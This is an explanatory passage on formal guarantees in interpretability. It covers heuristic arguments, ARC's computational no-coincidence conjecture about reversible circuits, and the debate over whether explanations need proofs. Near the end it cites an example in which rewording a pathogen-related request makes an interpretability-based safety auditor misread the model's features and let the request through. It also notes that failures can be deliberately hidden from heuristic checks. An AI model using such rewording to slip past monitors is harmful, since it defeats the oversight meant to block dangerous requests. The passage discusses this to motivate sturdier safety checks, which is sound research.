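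For the network G, such an argument can be very short. (This example is derived here.) Take a 3-SAT formula with 20 variables and 200 clauses. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so if the clauses are treated as independent, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2²⁰ × (7/8)²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶.

By this estimate, the formula is very likely unsatisfiable, which would make the circuit h faithful. This reasoning is good for randomly chosen clauses, but it fails if the builder first picked an assignment and then added only clauses which that assignment satisfies. Such a formula shows signs of how it was built, since each literal in a random clause agrees with the hidden assignment four times in seven instead of half the time. Correcting for this raises the estimate, but here not by nearly enough. Heuristic arguments are therefore least reliable when somebody may have hidden the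 failure on purpose.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Some true claims about networks might be true by coincidence, with no explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects otherwise, based on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC formulated a formal version of this principle in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, not circuits in the interpretability sense. These circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate's input can be recovered from its output.

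Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V output 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

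It would be an extreme coincidence for a random circuit to satisfy P. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of violating P by giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We would therefore expect about 2ⁿ violations, and the chance of having none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits, though, satisfy P for a clear reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in n zeros always gives an output that ends in n ones.

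P is a claim about all inputs, like faithfulness, and deciding it is coNP-hard. To see this, take any formula F and build a circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if F is true at x, and otherwise flips every bit of z. An input with z = 0 keeps its zeros exactly when F is true at x, so P holds exactly when F is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote says "satisfiable", which is a slip.)

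If V had to reject *every* circuit that violates P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. But V only has to reject 99% of random circuits, so it can accept a circuit without proving P, as long as it finds some structure that sets the circuit apart from nearly all random ones and could make P true. V may therefore accept a circuit that violates P. For example, if a circuit ignores its first n bits and is otherwise random, the expected number of different violations drops from 2ⁿ to 1, and P holds with probability about 1/e. V has to accept every such circuit that satisfies P, and detecting the ignored bits may be enough.

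So if the conjecture is true, every circuit with this universal property has a short explanation that a program can check quickly, but the explanation isn't a proof. This is consistent with the result that some faithful circuits probably have no short proofs of faithfulness. For interpretability, a similar principle for neural networks would mean that a surprising claim about all inputs never lacks a short explanation. The published conjecture doesn't establish that, since it concerns one property of one kind of Boolean circuit. It also covers only surprising properties. Random formulas with ten clauses per variable are nearly always unsatisfiable, so when h is faithful in a network built from one of them, there is no coincidence to explain. (This comparison is derived here.)

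### Objections and present status

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author, Eric Neyman, acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance.

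The formal statement could also fail to capture the informal idea. ARC rejected an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because V could have passed the test without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. A version about counting triangles in graphs was provable, but for a reason ARC found uninteresting. A similar shortcut might exist for reversible circuits. Commenters asked why the figure is 99%, and Neyman replied that it was a somewhat lazy way to avoid specifying how the share of rejected circuits should depend on n. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

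The term "outrageous coincidence" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on taste. Jacob Hilton of ARC suggests basing it on the length of the statement. About a thousand statements can be written in 10 bits, so if each had a 1% chance of being true, around ten would be true by luck and need no explanation.

There is a little experimental support. Neyman reports that small reversible circuits with property P, generated by a method a commenter proposed, had an obvious structure that accounted for the property. But small circuits may be a poor guide to large ones. He also notes that a disproof could show that every V misses some circuit without identifying which.

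ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time before publishing it. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes a more practical current goal of predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, with a guarantee of that accuracy. ARC has said it might lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false.

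### Whether interpretability needs guarantees

The argument for making formal guarantees a goal of interpretability is that people want to use explanations in ways that require such guarantees. An engineer who finds the part of a model behind a harmful behaviour would like to remove it, and to know that the behaviour can't return by another route and that nothing else has changed. These are claims about every input in some domain, and passing a set of tests can't establish them. Supporters don't usually expect a proof that a large model is safe on all possible inputs. They compare the task to debugging a web browser. Nobody can prove that the browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely.

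Without guarantees, an explanation that works on ordinary inputs can fail when somebody chooses the wording to avoid detection. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a safety auditor reads a language model's features to decide whether to block a request. On one request, the strongest features relate to growing a pathogen, and the auditor blocks it. After a small change in wording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as experiments, although the agenda is about supervising AI systems rather than explaining them.

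Some interpretability researchers, including Neel Nanda, prefer to work on real models and judge progress by experimental results, even if their understanding remains partial. The most serious objection to guarantees comes from attempts to prove them. The explanation of the transformers that find the largest number is accurate, but the shortest proofs guarantee much less than the networks achieve, largely because of noise that does no harm in practice. A field that accepted only proved explanations would reject good ones because of such noise, and might favour models and tasks simply because they are easy to verify.

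This is a strong objection to using proofs as the general test of an explanation. It is weaker when someone may be looking for the one input on which the model fails, because noise that is harmless on ordinary inputs may be harmful on that one. Heuristic arguments would avoid much of the work that proofs require, but G shows that they can also miss a deliberately hidden failure. They may not help people understand models either, since ARC doesn't require that humans be able to follow its explanations.
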